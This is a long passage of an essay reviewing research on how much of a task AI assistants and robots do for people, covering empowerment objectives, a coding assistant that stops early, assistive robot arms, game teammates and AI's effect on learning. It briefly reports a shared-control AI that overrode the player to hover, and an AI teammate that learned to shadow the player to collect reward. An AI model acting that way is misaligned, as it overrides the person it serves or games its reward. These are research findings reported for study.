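In simulations on a grid, a robot moved blocks out of the way of a simulated person. Inferring the person's goal worked best when the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. With a long list, the robot sometimes put a block on the person's goal. When the person started in the middle of the grid, surrounded by blocks, they reached their goal 50% of the time with a robot that inferred it from a long list. They always reached it with the empowerment robot, but took more steps than with a robot that inferred the goal from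 a short list that included it.

Twenty people then played a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft while an AI shared the controls. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the AI's training included a simplified measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time when it did not. But if Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the AI overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering spacecraft can still go almost anywhere.

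Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. Their "effective empowerment" measures how much can be learned about later states from a person's current action, given how the person actually behaves, whereas the earlier measure used the most influence the person could have. In a cooking game with a simulated human, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. In one cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred the partner's reward and 69 when it moved at random.

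Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, that they can eventually reach any state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals aren't spread evenly, and some require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and note that nobody would want an assistant to stop the couple from having the child.

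More recently, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extended the idea to groups by combining different people's power over time. It considers the goals people might have, because their actual goals change and are hard to identify.

Empowerment is closer to control than to wanting to do something. Imagine a machine with a separate button for every possible speech. Ruth could determine every word with one press, so she would have a great deal of empowerment, but she would still lose her evenings of writing. A machine like that would suit the photographer who wants to choose how her website looks without writing any code.

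### Empower: stopping where a choice begins

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but write too much, so the programmer accepts a large block and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. Clarifying questions could prevent this, but they would interrupt the programmer. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious code and stop before the programmer has a real choice to make.

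The training starts with a collection of finished programs, which in the experiments came from a language model standing in for a human programmer. The method cuts each program at a random point. A second language model then reads the part before the cut and estimates how likely the actual continuation is. The method keeps the longest stretch of that continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. In symbols, it picks the largest length *i* for which

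−log₂ *P*(next *i* tokens | text so far) < *η*

where tokens are words or pieces of words. In the version that Ellis and colleagues tested with people, *η* was 4, which puts the threshold at a probability of 1/16. If the model gives each token a 90% chance, 26 tokens in a row stay above the threshold. A single token with a 5% chance falls below it. An assistant trained in this way on wedding speeches might finish "Ladies and" with "gentlemen", and stop before the story about the groom.

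A predictable action has little effective empowerment because it gives little information about the future. If everyone would type the same next line, we learn almost nothing about where the program is going when a particular programmer types it. Mathematically, the effective empowerment of the next token can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. But an uncertain token may still matter little. The name of a temporary variable, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

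Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with an ordinary assistant limited to 20 tokens at a time. Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
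| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015, where *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if people had no preference). Its acceptance rate was 31% higher, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. These figures imply that the average person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so people preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program.

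Participants may have liked Empower because it stopped at the right places, or because it interrupted them less and gave them less to read. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't include an assistant that was equally quiet but stopped at arbitrary points. Tests with a simulated programmer give some support to the first explanation. Empower led to more correct programs than an assistant limited to 10 tokens, so short suggestions alone don't explain its success. All the tests used competition-style programming problems and fairly small models, while current assistants can write whole programs.

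### Is predictable work unwanted work?

Empower assumes that people would rather not write what a model can predict. That is often true of experienced programmers, who have typed the same opening lines hundreds of times, but a beginner may want to write those lines themselves.

Suppose the trainee who hopes to become a web developer is writing her first contact form. Almost every line is routine enough for a language model to predict easily, but the lines are new to her, and she wants to practice writing them until she doesn't need to look anything up. Empower would finish them for her and stop at the first unusual design decision, which is the part she is least ready to handle alone. She might accept every suggestion because each one is correct, and end up with a working form that she couldn't write by herself.

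Some people who aren't learners also want to do predictable things themselves. Much of knitting is repeating the same stitches. The care-home resident who did her own make-up may well have done it much the same way each morning, but no one watching would have concluded that she wanted a nurse to take over.

The assumption also becomes riskier as models improve. Ellis and colleagues did not show the predicting model the problem each program was meant to solve. With the problem, it could presumably have predicted much more of the solution. Similarly, a model given all of Ruth's letters might predict most of her speech, including the jokes. If it could predict every word, it would be Nozick's result machine, and an assistant that finished whatever was predictable would write the whole speech for her.

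So predictability can help an assistant decide where to stop for someone who wants a result but also wants to make the important choices, though it doesn't show whether a person wants this. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with inferring people's goals, and the trainee's case is a good reason to do so. If the assistant asked her once which parts she wanted to practise, it could leave those to her and keep finishing the predictable lines elsewhere.

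## Choosing whether to complete the task, share it, coach or stand back

A helper that has worked out what someone wants still has to decide how much of the task to do. This is easy with Tom, who should get a finished speech, but harder with people who want to hand over only part of the work, as most people in the surveys did.

### Matching the help to the want

Completing the task suits people who want only the result. A baker who wants a website so customers can find his opening hours has to say what the hours are, but a helper should ask him other questions only if the answers would improve the site. Coaching would make him spend time on a lesson he doesn't want.

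The photographer won't write any code either, but she wants control, so the assistant should do the work under her direction. It can pick a sensible layout for the baker and build the page, but it should show the photographer some layouts and wait for her to choose. Asking for all her instructions at the start won't be enough, because some choices only come up once she can see a page.

People who want to do the task need the helper to stand back, and to coach them if they get stuck and ask. The helper can still take on chores around the task, such as paying for the retired engineer's web address. People who want the skill usually need coaching, since they have to do some of the work to learn.

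Sam will welcome help as long as he can still say that he wrote his speech. One way to find the limit is to imagine him telling his daughter exactly what help he had. If the assistant asked him for memories, checked a date and told him that the second half dragged, he could tell her all of that and still say he wrote the speech. But if it wrote three paragraphs and he approved them, he would have to add "with some help".

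Custom settles some of these cases. Readers accept that novelists have editors, but nobody thinks a runner who took a taxi for one mile has run a marathon. Sam may be stricter than custom, so the assistant should ask what help he would accept before suggesting any sentences.

### Planning, carrying out and deciding

To share a task well, a helper has to leave the person the parts that matter to them. It helps to separate planning the work, doing it, and deciding whether the result is good enough. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to divide these between a person and an AI: the AI proposes and the person decides, the person proposes and the AI criticises, or the AI decides while the person watches. The photographer needs a different arrangement, in which she plans and decides while the assistant does the work in between.

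A large task may call for different kinds of help with different parts. Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to help her turn a shoebox of her late grandmother's recipe cards into a family cookbook. She wants her cousins to have the recipes by Christmas. She hates typing but is looking forward to testing the dishes with her daughter and writing the story behind each one.

| | Planning | Carrying it out | Final decision |
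|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the cards | The assistant suggests a layout | The assistant types from photographs | Nadia settles any words it can't read |
| Testing the recipes | The assistant lists missing amounts and oven temperatures | Nadia and her daughter cook | Nadia judges whether the dish tastes right |
| Writing the stories | Nadia chooses which to tell | Nadia writes, and the assistant asks questions if she wants | Nadia decides when a story is finished |

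So the assistant completes the typing, shares the testing, and coaches or stands back for the stories. Doing everything it could would be a mistake, because a chat assistant can type and write but can't cook, so it would write the stories and leave Nadia the cooking. An even split would be no better, because she doesn't want to give up half of the stories.

Even the typing involves some decisions. If a card calls for "butter the size of an egg", the assistant might change that to 50 grams. The cousins would find the weight easier to use, but Nadia may want to keep her grandmother's words. The assistant should type what the card says and list its suggested changes, so that Nadia can decide on them all at once.

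Nadia's wants may also conflict. If she has written 21 of the 30 stories by mid-December, the assistant could finish the other nine in a minute, or it could suggest printing the book with blank pages for her to fill in by hand. With the blank pages, the cousins would then get their recipes on time, and she would still write every story.

If Nadia's brother had asked for the same book only to give the cousins the recipes, the assistant could do everything except the cooking. It could also ask whether he wants any stories.

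### Help that people did not need

A helper may complete a task because the person looks slow or unsure. In 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published a trial that suggests this can leave the person less able to do the task alone. They randomly divided 72 nursing-home residents into three groups and gave them a simple jigsaw puzzle. They helped one group, only encouraged another, and left the third alone. When the residents later worked without help, the helped group did worse than before, while the encouraged group did better. The helped residents also found the task harder and felt less confident.

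Nobody needed the finished jigsaw. The trial measured how well residents did the puzzle, but not whether they wanted to do it, and some may have been glad of the company. Still, help that makes people less confident may also make them more hesitant, and a helper could mistake that hesitancy for a wish to hand the work over, as with the programmers who began to wait for the AI.

### Who steers the robot

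People who can't do a task unaided may still care how much of it a machine does for them. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to fetch objects with a robotic arm, for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some steered the arm by hand, giving a command for each movement and turn of the gripper. Others clicked an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. By the end, both groups took about the same time. The automatic mode took much less effort, but its users weren't correspondingly more satisfied.

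*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues that appears to describe the same trial, reports how people rated the arm's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 2.00 for the automatic mode and 2.19 for the manual mode, although the self-esteem rating alone was slightly higher for the automatic mode. The paper reports no test of these small differences, and each person used only one mode, so the ratings don't show that people prefer manual control.

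The two groups also seemed to judge the arm differently. People who used the automatic mode were much less satisfied if they needed more clicks (a correlation of −0.90). Satisfaction with the manual mode depended much less on clicks (−0.30) and hardly at all on time (−0.10). This would make sense if people judged the automatic arm by its results but also valued steering the manual one themselves. With so few people, though, one unusual person could have produced the pattern. In interviews, users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge.

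In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) divided a task more finely, using a robot that feeds people with limited mobility. The ten participants always chose which piece of fruit to eat. In the least automatic version, they also chose how the fork should pick it up, at what angle it should approach their mouth, and when. In other versions, the robot took over one of these choices. Participants showed no clear preference for the more automatic versions, and neither did eight more people who watched videos online. Karim (2023) also notes that users in several robot feeding studies did not always prefer full automation.

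When people ate alone, they preferred to give the robot spoken commands, but a screen became more popular when they ate with someone else. A helper therefore can't assume that a person will want to direct it the same way in every setting.

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), tested a feeding robot outside the laboratory. Six people with motor impairments used it to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one man used it for ten meals at home over five days. Users selected each bite on a picture of the plate and could pause the robot, send it back or redirect it at any time. This let them deal with many problems that the robot couldn't handle alone, such as a missed bite or a sudden cough. Most users rated it better than a caregiver for independence and control.

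One of the disabled researchers who helped design the system had for a long time let only his mother feed him. He wanted the system because, with a robot, "it would be me feeding me". The robot would carry every forkful, but he would count himself as the one doing the feeding because he would direct it. What counts as doing a task oneself therefore depends partly on the person, and a helper can't tell just by looking at who makes the movements.

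One response to these differences is to let people adjust the help they get. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, set how they shared control with a robotic arm. All 17 arrived at a setting. But people may need to change their setting often, since the help they need can vary during the day with pain or fatigue, as *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) points out.

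### "Do it for me" and "do it with me"

Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, built two assistants for office and design software. One tried to carry out the whole task from a typed request. The other gave illustrated steps, with buttons that would do the routine ones. Twenty people tried both on tasks in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program none of them had used before.

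| | Automatic assistant | Guiding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished the spreadsheet tasks | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the design tasks | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the spreadsheet tasks completed | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the design tasks completed | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Rounds of trial and error | 192 | 89 |

Most people felt more in control with the guiding assistant (18 of 20 for spreadsheets and 16 of 20 for design), and 16 of 20 thought it taught them more about the software. Here preference and performance mostly agreed, partly because the automatic assistant worked badly. When asked to colour the quantities above 40 in one column, it could colour the whole sheet. About three quarters of the trial and error with it involved undoing its mistakes, and six people gave up on it. Current assistants are far more reliable, so these figures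 are weak evidence of how people would choose between guidance and automation that works.

The minority is more informative because better results can't explain their choice. Six people, mostly men who worked in computer science, favoured the automatic assistant even though it hadn't finished any of their tasks. One of them didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and said, "I just want to get the work done." An older participant who had little patience for experimenting also wanted the assistant to do the work. Guidance would have been the wrong help for both of them, however good it was. By contrast, a participant who wanted "to learn the software while doing the task" would still have a reason to choose guidance even if the automatic assistant never made a mistake.

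### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

Zhu and colleagues compared three forms of help that all used the same language model. In their experiment, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and earned a bonus based on their gains. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help, and could play any turn without it. The advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. The delegate made the move, and the player couldn't stop it.

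When participants were asked which they would use again, 44.0% chose the advisor, 19.3% the delegate and 15.2% the coach, while 21.4% wanted none of them. But participants seemed to earn the most money with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the advisor. The delegate's effect was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after correcting for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10), so the advantage is uncertain.

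The advisor and the coach may have helped less because people often didn't follow them. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29.4% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Fewer than a third changed their own offer after hearing from the coach.

Someone who only wanted the bonus probably lost money by turning down the delegate. But players may have preferred the advisor for several reasons. One liked having "full control". Another, who wanted no help, didn't trust AI, and players weren't told in the instructions that this AI bargained better than people usually do. Players may also have cared about fairness, which isn't counted in the score, since people in this game tend to favour even swaps. A helper should respond differently in each case, for instance by showing its record to a person who distrusts it.

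Within a single game, players also used the AI for about half of their own offers (43% to 55%, depending on the kind of help), but for only 26% to 29% of their decisions to accept or decline someone else's. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because those decisions were simpler. Players may also have wanted help with planning but preferred to make the final decision themselves.

The paper proposes a delegate that waits briefly before each move, then makes it unless the player objects. That would suit someone who mainly wants the result but also wants the option to step in. It would save little work for someone who felt they had to check every move, and it wouldn't help someone who enjoys the bargaining.

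### Teammates that let the player play

In some tasks, a helper that makes success less likely can still be the better helper. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match of *Honor of Kings*, an online game in which two teams of five fight each other. A high personal score as "most valuable player" received more votes than winning. Players also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlights and collect more resources.

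The researchers then retrained AI teammates to help with these personal goals. Their first method rewarded the AI whenever the player achieved one. In simulated matches, this went wrong because the AI was rewarded for things the player would have done anyway. It learned to follow the player around for the whole match, and the team won far less often.

A better method gave credit only for what the AI's help added:

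*Δ*(*s*, *a*) = *E*[*G* | *s*, *a*] − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is the AI's action, and *G* measures how well the player goes on to achieve their personal goals. *E*[*G* | *s*, *a*] is the expected value of *G* after that action, and *V*(*s*) is the expected value with an ordinary AI teammate. If a player would have got a highlight anyway, *Δ* is zero and the AI gains nothing by staying nearby. The method encourages only actions with a positive *Δ*, and the AI also keeps its original reward for winning.

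The 30 players then played matches with four AI teammates, without knowing which kind they had.

| | Ordinary AI | Retrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won, top 1% of players | 52% | 46.7% |
| Matches won, top 30% of players | 34% | 30% |
| Personal score, top 1% | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Personal score, top 30% | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights, top 1% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Highlights, top 30% | 0.37 | 0.75 |

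Players won less often with the retrained AI but liked it more. Winning was only one of the things they wanted. Sometimes the AI helped by standing back. In one match, it left a monster for the player to defeat, whereas the ordinary AI had competed for it.

Someone who wants to earn a highlight could be disappointed to learn later that a teammate stepped aside for them. The players didn't know when this was happening, so their ratings can't show whether they would have minded.

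### Signs of a wrong choice

Since a helper will sometimes choose badly, it should keep watching how the person responds. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tourist who asks an AI to plan a week in Rome. The AI delivers a full itinerary without explaining its choices, then misreads the tourist's follow-up questions. The tourist gives up and does the research by hand. Shen and colleagues suggest that edits, timing and requests for clarification could help an assistant notice such trouble earlier.

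Giving up can also leave the person with a worse result. In simulations of travel planning, a language model played the user. When the user stopped after too many rounds without progress, the plan scored 18% to 39% lower than if the user and assistant had carried on. Real people may be more or less patient than the simulated user, but an assistant shouldn't assume that someone who has stopped complaining has what they need.

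If a person redoes the assistant's work, the assistant should look at what they keep. Suppose it drafts a story about plum dumplings for Nadia's cookbook. If she corrects the name of the village, she has found a mistake. If she deletes the draft and retells the story in her own words with the same facts, she probably wanted to write it, though she may just have disliked the style.

Silence is harder to interpret. If Tom goes quiet after the assistant delivers a finished speech, he may be happy with it. If the assistant was coaching him and his answers shrank to a word or two before stopping, he has probably lost patience with the questions. Ruth might go quiet because she is busy writing, and a message asking whether she is all right would interrupt her. The assistant can avoid guessing by telling people at the start how to get more help and then leaving them alone.

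A person who asks for the answer, gets a hint and asks again has seen what a hint offers and turned it down. The assistant should normally give them the answer, unless they had asked it to hold the answer back. Another hint would make sense if the first was confusing, but a person who writes "please just tell me" is unlikely to want a clearer hint.

When the assistant realizes it has chosen the wrong way to help, it should change its approach for the rest of the task and keep what the person has already done. If it has been coaching Tom, it can use his answers to write the finished speech. If it has been writing Nadia's stories, it should remove its remaining drafts from the file, without offering to improve them, and go back to typing the cards.

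## When a person asks for the answer but also wants the skill

Some people tell an assistant in advance to hold answers back. In September, Clare, a nursing student who struggles with statistics, wrote, "Give me hints, not answers, even if I beg. I want to be able to do this on my own." In November she typed, "Just tell me the answer to question 4," and the assistant couldn't follow both messages.

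### Wanting not to want the answer

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Suppose Clare wants the answer to a problem and also wants to work it out herself. Both are first-order desires. If she also wishes she didn't want the answer, that wish is a second-order desire.

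Some second-order desires are fairly idle. Clare might wish she found statistics fascinating without wanting that fascination to determine how she spends tonight. Frankfurt used "second-order volition" for the stronger case of wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example "I want to want to concentrate on my work."

Frankfurt's best-known case is an addict who wants a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moves him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasted him with an addict who has the same two desires but doesn't care which one determines what he does.

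Clare may be like the unwilling addict, asking for the answer but wishing she weren't. Or she may have decided that, with little time left, handing in the work matters more than practising. In that case, she is acting on the desire she wants to act on. Her request would read the same either way. If she added "I know I shouldn't, but", that would suggest the first, though people also say this when they're embarrassed about something they have firmly decided to do.

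Gary Watson and other critics of Frankfurt have asked why a second-order desire should count for more, since it is only another desire. Clare's wish that she didn't want shortcuts may come from her father calling them lazy, not from her own disapproval. An assistant that always favored the second-order desire would then be following her father's judgment instead of hers.

Clare can also want the answer tonight and the skill by her January exam, and not want to be rid of either desire. She then has a scheduling problem, and the assistant can help with each at a different time.

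### The assistance dilemma

The conflict matters only if getting the answer means Clare learns less of the skill. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, called the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. If a tutor helps too much, it does the thinking the student needed to practise, but if it helps too little, students get stuck and spend time and effort on mistakes they learn nothing from. Koedinger and Aleven regarded finding the right balance as a basic unsolved problem in teaching.

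The right amount of help depends partly on what the student already knows. If Clare has never seen a chi-squared test, she may learn more from studying a complete solution than from half an hour of wrong guesses. Once she has done five, a complete solution leaves her nothing to practise. So an assistant can't assume that withholding the answer is always the better way to teach.

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) illustrates the downside of giving too little help. The experiment compared four AI teaching assistants for programming. Two answered directly, and two used the Socratic method, asking questions that lead students towards an answer. One assistant of each type had the context of the problem. Students whose assistant asked questions without that context sent an average of 11.1 messages per problem, compared with averages of 4.1 to 5.1 in the other groups.

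### Practice with AI, then a test without it

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two kinds of chatbot with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. A journal published the final version in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and the rest had a version that gave hints but not answers.

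The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. Compared with students who had never had AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam, and those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

Teachers had also given the hint-giving chatbot correct solutions and common mistakes, which the plain one lacked. The students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The researchers found little sign that its errors in reasoning explained the lower exam scores, and concluded that students had used it as a "crutch". Current models would rarely get such problems wrong, but students could still rely on them in the same way.

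*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and in the third they answered questions about short texts. Participants could skip any problem. Half or slightly more of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems.

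| Last three problems | Solved, after losing the AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing the AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but someone with the AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. For the second experiment, they screened people beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank but remained statistically significant, while the gap in skipped problems was no longer significant.

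In that second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The final problems also came within minutes, so the experiments didn't test whether the effect lasts.

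### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers with the assistant scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

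Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers who had the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
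| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The last three groups did at least as well as the average programmer without AI. The two people in the final row had the assistant write the code, as those in the first row did, but then asked questions about it. So getting the answer may do little harm if the person then studies it. But two people are far too few to establish this, and they may have been more curious or more able than the rest. People are often advised to retype the assistant's code by hand, but doing so made no notable difference to quiz scores.

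Programmers without the assistant also ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught them a lot, since the two groups differed most on debugging questions. If so, someone learning to program may lose more by handing over an error message than by handing over routine typing.

Access to AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but none did during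 the second. Leaving out those who admitted breaking them roughly halves the immediate gain.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% used it purely to do the work for them. Graders rated this group's first essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without help. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments in which researchers steered some learners away from simply taking answers, which raised later test scores in four of the experiments.

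Together, these trials suggest that Clare would lose something if she regularly copied answers, but much less, or perhaps nothing, if she used the assistant to understand them.

### What the participants wanted

The trials measured what people could do afterwards, not whether they got what they wanted. In the Turkish school, the practice problems counted towards students' grades, so students had good reason to want the answers even if they didn't want to learn. One of the researchers told PsyPost that students in traditional schooling tend to use ordinary AI tools "as an answer machine". Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, but few adults take a 13-minute online study to get better at fractions.

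Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same fee, so someone who only wanted the money lost nothing by learning less. They acknowledge that the programmers had less reason to learn Trio than if they had needed it for their jobs. In an early version of the study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

A few programmers did seem to want the skill, at least in hindsight. Some who had used the assistant said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked. These comments come close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, but the programmers made them just after a quiz had shown them what they didn't know. They might not have cared about the skill an hour earlier or a week later.

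People also ask for answers more often when asking is easy. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which making AI help easier to get led people to use it more, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Easier access probably didn't change how much they cared about the puzzles, so an easy request is weak evidence that a person has given up a longer-held aim.

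Others ask because they doubt themselves. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied students learning to write mathematical proofs. Early access to AI raised their homework scores but made no significant difference to their scores on the next exam, which they took without it. When students could later choose how much AI to use, the less confident ones used it more, and students who used the chatbot more tended to score lower on exams. A less confident student may want the skill as much as anyone and may need encouragement more than a refusal.

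Students can also misjudge how being given an answer affects their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot in Turkey did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Clare may ask for the answer because she thinks reading it will teach her as much as working it out. If so, she still wants to learn, and the assistant can help by explaining that she may learn less from reading it.

### Study modes

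The largest AI companies now offer settings for people who want to learn, including ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode may ask what a student already knows, explain in steps and check understanding, but it sometimes gives a direct answer. Students can add their level, their deadline and what they are trying to do. If they allow ChatGPT to remember past chats, it may also use learning goals from those chats.

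An adult can usually turn ChatGPT's study mode on from a menu and off with the backspace key. At launch, OpenAI listed this easy switching among the mode's features, while BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* pointed out that parents had no way to keep a child in study mode.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can now make the teenager's new chats start in study mode, either always or during set hours. Both settings are off by default. The teenager can't change them but can unlink the accounts, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. Administrators of some university and school accounts can also require study mode. In all these cases, the mode doesn't apply to certain kinds of chat, such as those in projects.

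When a parent turns on study mode, it reflects what the parent wants the teenager to want. The teenager may share that wish, or may only want to finish the homework. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a locked study mode as evidence that the teenager has a second-order desire, even if it has to respect the lock. Clare does have such a desire, but an adult with an ordinary account can turn study mode off the moment she is tempted.

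There is little evidence so far about how well these modes work in ordinary use. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated them systematically in live classrooms. *TeachLM* (2025) tested the three companies' modes by hand and found that none spent much time learning a student's goal or motivation, and that ChatGPT still gave answers away with little prompting. The companies have released several new models since then, so these observations may be out of date.

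Studies of similar tutors have had mixed results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which Google's LearnLM drafted messages for human tutors to check. Students with this help got the first question of their next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors alone, although the margins of error overlapped. One tutor sometimes overrode LearnLM's questions because students "just got frustrated" and lost interest.

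Students can also turn to another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, 23% of those with the well-informed Socratic assistant did so, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though with about 30 students in the group, the difference could be due to chance. But *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) found that graduate students who had worked with a Socratic tutor later used ordinary chatbots more for understanding. If that holds more widely, a teaching mode could gradually change what people ask for.

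### Which instruction to follow

Clare is entitled to change her mind, and she knows things in November that she couldn't have known in September, such as how much other work she has. But if the assistant simply follows her latest request, her earlier instruction achieves nothing. She wrote "even if I beg" because she expected an evening like this one.

If the assistant follows Clare's earlier instruction instead, it acts like the crew of Ulysses, who kept him tied to the mast when he begged them to let him go. The crew knew he was hearing the Sirens, but the assistant can't tell whether Clare is tempted or has a good reason to ask. She can also get the answer from another chatbot within a minute, and withholding it might wrong her.

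The exact wording of the earlier instruction matters. "I'm trying to learn statistics" describes an aim and leaves the method open. "I prefer hints" sets a default, which a later request can replace without conflict. The assistant has much reason to withhold the answer only if the person, like Clare, said in advance what to do about a later request for it.

A third option is to remind Clare once and then do as she asks: "You asked me in September to stick to hints. Would you like a hint, or the answer this time?" The reminder takes a few seconds to read and leaves the decision to her. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a somewhat similar maths tutor, which withholds answers by default but gives them to students who specifically ask. Unlike Clare, those students had the default chosen for them by the researchers.

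A calculation with invented payoffs shows when a reminder is worthwhile. Let *r* be the probability that Clare would regret getting the answer. Suppose that half the people who would regret it choose a hint when reminded, and that the reminder itself subtracts 1 point.

| What the assistant does | She would regret the answer | She would stand by her request | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer at once | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*r* |
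| Keeps to hints | 10 | −10 | 20*r* − 10 |
| Reminds her, then does as she asks | 4 | 9 | 9 − 5*r* |

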